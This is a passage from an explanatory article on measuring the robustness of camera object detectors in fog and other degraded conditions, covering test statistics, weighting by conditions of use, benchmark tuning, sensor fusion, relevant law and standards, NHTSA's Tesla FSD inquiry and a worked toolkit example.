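If a simulator always produces the same images from the same settings, running the grid twice would give 1,944 passes and no new information. The chosen settings also have no sampling error, since the grid includes every combination of them. The remaining uncertainty is about conditions outside the grid, such as fog halfway between two levels, a different junction, or a dirty lens, and a formula based only on the number of scenarios can't measure it.

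Corrupted copies of the same photograph are not independent tests. The COCO-C protocol turns each photograph into 75 degraded versions, so 100 photographs produce 7,500 test images. If a detector finds the main object in all of them, treating the images as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 3/7,500, or 0.04%, on its miss rate. But if one photograph shows a large red bus in the middle of a road, finding the bus in all 75 copies is little evidence that the detector would find harder objects.

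Counting photographs is safer. If testers drew the 100 photographs at random from the conditions of use, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such photographs would have even one copy, out of 75, on which the detector fails. This bound is 75 times as high as the first one, and it covers only those 75 degradations, which may not include the kind of fog in which the detector will be used.

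The same reasoning applies to intervals around an average score. Testers can estimate how much mAP might vary by repeatedly drawing photographs at random, each with all its copies, and recalculating the score. For video, they should draw whole drives, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### The same results under different weather

Testers often give every condition equal weight because that is how they built the test. To estimate a failure rate in use, they have to multiply the failure rate in each condition c by how often the condition occurs, and add up the results:

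$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

In this invented example, one detector has the same miss rates everywhere, but the weather differs between two regions:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of tests | Share of driving, dry region | Share of driving, foggy coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 25% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 4% | 25% | 9% | 15% |
| Fog by day | 20% | 25% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Fog at night | 60% | 25% | 0.1% | 5% |
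| Overall miss rate | | 21.3% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The overall miss rate is 21.3% in the tests, 1.5% in the dry region and 6.3% on the coast. All three figures are correct, but they apply to different mixes of conditions. On the coast, foggy nights account for 5% of the driving and almost half of the misses. In the dry region, most misses occur in clear weather because it is nearly always clear there.

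A weighted average can also hide a danger. A developer could truthfully advertise that the detector in the dry region finds 98.5% of objects, even though it misses most of them on a foggy night. The report therefore has to give the rate for each condition as well as the average.

Rare conditions also add uncertainty. If testers ran only 20 foggy-night tests and saw no failures, the true miss rate in those conditions could still be as high as 14%. On the coast, that could raise the overall miss rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, however many tests the detector had passed in clear weather.

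### Claims that one failure can refute

A single miss refutes the claim "this detector finds every pedestrian in fog" once someone has checked that the annotation is correct and that the image falls within the claim's scope. No number of successes can prove the claim, because the detector might still miss a pedestrian on the next foggy street.

Testers can prove or disprove a claim about a fixed list of images by checking every image. For example, they can run a detector on COCO's 5,000 validation images at fog severities 1 to 3, which makes 15,000 images, and find out whether its mAP stays above 40 on them. The result is certain for those images, but it does not show how the detector would perform in real fog.

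A single failure does not refute a claim about a failure rate. A detector that misses exactly 1% of pedestrians has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent tests. To reject the claim that a detector misses at most 1%, testers would need to see more misses than a 1% rate could plausibly produce.

### What repeated tuning does to a benchmark

Suppose a detector fails three of 972 random tests. The developers add similar images to the training set and retrain the detector, which then passes all 972 of the same tests. The bound of 0.31% doesn't apply, because the developers changed the detector in response to these tests. A fresh random sample would show whether it improved everywhere or only in situations resembling the three failures.

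Choosing the detector with the best test score can inflate the reported result, even if nobody trains on the test images. Suppose a laboratory builds 20 versions of a detector, all with a true mAP of 20 under corruption, and the random choice of test images gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If these variations are independent, the highest of the 20 scores, which the laboratory publishes, will be about 20.9 on average. In practice, the scores of versions tested on the same images tend to shift together, so the inflation is usually smaller.

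On a public benchmark, many laboratories make such choices for years and mostly publish their winners. The scores gradually come to measure how well developers have adapted to that benchmark. Rankings may hold up better than the scores themselves if everyone has tuned about equally hard. To support a claim about how a detector will perform in use, though, testers need images that had no influence on its design, and should use them only once or very few times. They should also state how many versions they tried.

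### When the detector fails but the system does not

A detector is usually one part of a larger system. Vassilev and colleagues describe testing individual components such as perception first, then validating the full vehicle. If a camera misses a permanent stop sign, for example, a stored map may still show it. But the map won't show a temporary sign at roadworks or the folding sign on a school bus, and it helps less if the car's position estimate is wrong.

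Tracking can bridge a gap of a few frames, and other sensors can detect obstacles the camera misses. Multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles in clear weather and 41% in fog. If fog is present 10% of the time, the overall miss rate is 5%. For a second sensor with the same rates, multiplying 5% by 5% suggests that both miss the same obstacle only 0.25% of the time, but this ignores the fact that fog raises both miss rates at once.

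Fog affects both sensors at once, however. Even if their misses are otherwise unrelated, the rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 = 1.7\%$$

This is almost seven times as high as the first estimate. Testers should therefore measure how often the sensors fail together in each condition. Combining different types of sensor helps most when different weather conditions impair them. Vassilev and colleagues note that glare and fog hamper cameras, while water droplets in heavy rain interfere with LiDAR.

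A fallback needs to suit the task too. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must never collide with a person. A simple monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses, without having to identify the obstacle. A road vehicle can't rely on such a simple rule, because it would be of little use if it stopped for everything the laser sensed. It should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down for a moving car.

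The system can also fail when the detector works. The planning software may react too late to a correct detection, or the brakes may be weak. A human driver works as a fallback only if the warning comes early enough and the driver notices it. A detector study can't measure any of this, so its result supports claims only about the detector.

### What law and standards ask for

Laws and standards leave most of the choice of tests to developers. Once the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Developers will have to state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum mAP or maximum failure rate. It also lets developers use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, so they can meet the requirement partly outside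 the detector. Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles, which come under separate EU approval rules.

Three international standards deal more closely with the problem. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second explains how to use formal methods, including mathematical verification of small networks.

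ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise in a road vehicle when nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones. Testing at a grid of fog levels mainly helps with the known scenarios, while random tests and drives on real roads are better suited to finding unknown ones.

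ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its role. A corruption score would be one piece of that evidence, and developers would still have to explain why the tested conditions represent those on the road.

### Field evidence from crashes in poor visibility

Field evidence avoids some of the assumptions behind a test because the conditions and the deployed system are real. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, shows how much such evidence can establish about a detector. FSD steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras.

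NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or similar conditions. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry moved in March 2026 to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

The alleged defect is in what Tesla calls degradation detection, the part of the software that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no warning until just before impact. In several crashes that Tesla disclosed in its answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

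If NHTSA's account is right, these crashes refute any claim that FSD always sees the vehicle ahead or warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks whether several sweeping public statements are accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Whether the crashes contradict his statement depends on whether "can operate" means "can sometimes drive" or "can drive safely".

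The crashes also give a rough idea of how much vulnerability remains after a repair. Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed, and apparently would have made no difference in the other six. The nine crashes are not a random sample of dangerous situations, so they don't show that the update removes a third of the risk.

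We can't calculate a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA suspects that this led to under-reporting. The number of miles driven in fog is also missing. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a crash rate for fog.

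The safety advantage in Tesla's general figures depends heavily on the comparison. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision. That is at least seven times as far as Tesla's estimate for the average US car, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. Neither comparison separates driving in fog from driving in sunshine, and people may choose to use FSD on easier roads.

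Crash records also can't easily isolate the detector's effect. A crash may result from a missed vehicle, late planning, a weak warning or an inattentive driver, and often from several of these. In 2024, for instance, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This change could affect the number of crashes even if the detector's output stayed the same.

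In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for much of what a good sensitivity study would contain. Tesla must state the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the measured density or visibility where available. For two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility, NHTSA wants the threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test images with fog, glare or dust. It also wants the exact software version for each crash. The request excludes ordinary rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with.

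Most of the answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer the question about changes that reduce false alarms and any misses those changes cause. Tesla can ask for confidential treatment, so the public may never see the most useful figures. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as under way after a crash in October.

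In that crash, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a parked police car in California. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active or that visibility played a part. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases from federal records, which are so heavily redacted that outsiders can learn little from them. None of these crashes should be counted as a detector failure in poor visibility until someone establishes the conditions and the state of the software.

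### A worked example from a testing toolkit

NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, applies graded changes to images and measures their effect on a model. One of its tutorials tests a YOLO11 detector on 26 drone photographs. One series of tests blurs the photographs with five filter widths from 1 to 41 pixels, and another adds five amounts of "salt" noise (white specks), from none up to half of the image. The first setting in each series leaves the photographs unchanged, so both series should start from the same mAP, which provides a simple check that the software works.

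The tutorial publishes its code and settings, so anyone can repeat the test. It also plots mAP at every level of blur or noise instead of giving a single average, and mAP drops sharply as the level increases. But the test uses only 26 photographs. Even if these were a random sample of the images the detector will process in use, and it had made no serious mistake on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 11%.

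The tutorial discards boxes with a confidence score below 0.25 before it calculates mAP. A standard COCO evaluation would keep them, so the tutorial's mAP isn't comparable with standard COCO mAP.

The graphs have several wrong labels. The legend gives the model as "ConvNext", which is a different network, and the vertical axis is labeled as relative mAP, although the plotted values are absolute. The noise results are plotted from 1 to 41, the filter widths for blur, instead of from 0 to 0.5. The mAP values are unaffected, but a reader who saw only the graphs would attribute them to the wrong model and to impossible noise levels.

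Another part of the tutorial hides random areas of each image to find which areas a detection depends on, and relates the result to the detector's confidence. This analysis skips any image in which the detector finds nothing. Suppose heavy blur leaves detections in only four of the 26 photographs, all showing large, obvious vehicles. Their average confidence could be higher than the average for the 26 unblurred photographs, even though the detector finds nothing in the other 22. A report needs to state how many images the analysis skipped and why.

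### What an adequate report contains

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see exactly which claim it supports. The following invented entries describe a street detector that its developers retrained on foggy images:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, default head, 640 by 640 pixel input, with the software and device used |
| Threshold | 0.30, chosen on clear images and kept for all tests |
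| Test images | 3,000 photographs from 600 randomly chosen junctions in one city, none used in training |
| Changes and severity | Real fog, with measured visibility of 200, 100 and 50 metres |
| Results by condition | By day, the detector found 97%, 93% and 71% of cars within 40 metres |
| False alarms | 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 per image |
| Worst result | 48% of cars found, at night with 50 metres of visibility |
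| Uncertainty | For the 93% result, a 95% interval of 91% to 95%, from resampling whole junctions |
| Tuning | Six versions compared on other images; one run on the test images |
| Exclusions | 14 photographs with unclear annotations; no tests in snow, glare or heavy rain |

If the developers use synthetic fog, they should name the program and report its settings and the measured strength of the change. They should also report the score on clear images.

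These results support the claim that, by day and with visibility of at least 100 metres, version 2.1 at a threshold of 0.30 finds at least 90% of cars within 40 metres at junctions in this city. The lower end of the interval is 91%, one percentage point above the claimed rate. The claim excludes night-time and thicker fog because the detector did much worse in them, and snow because nobody tested it. It also doesn't cover whether a car with this detector will stop in time, because that would require testing the whole vehicle.
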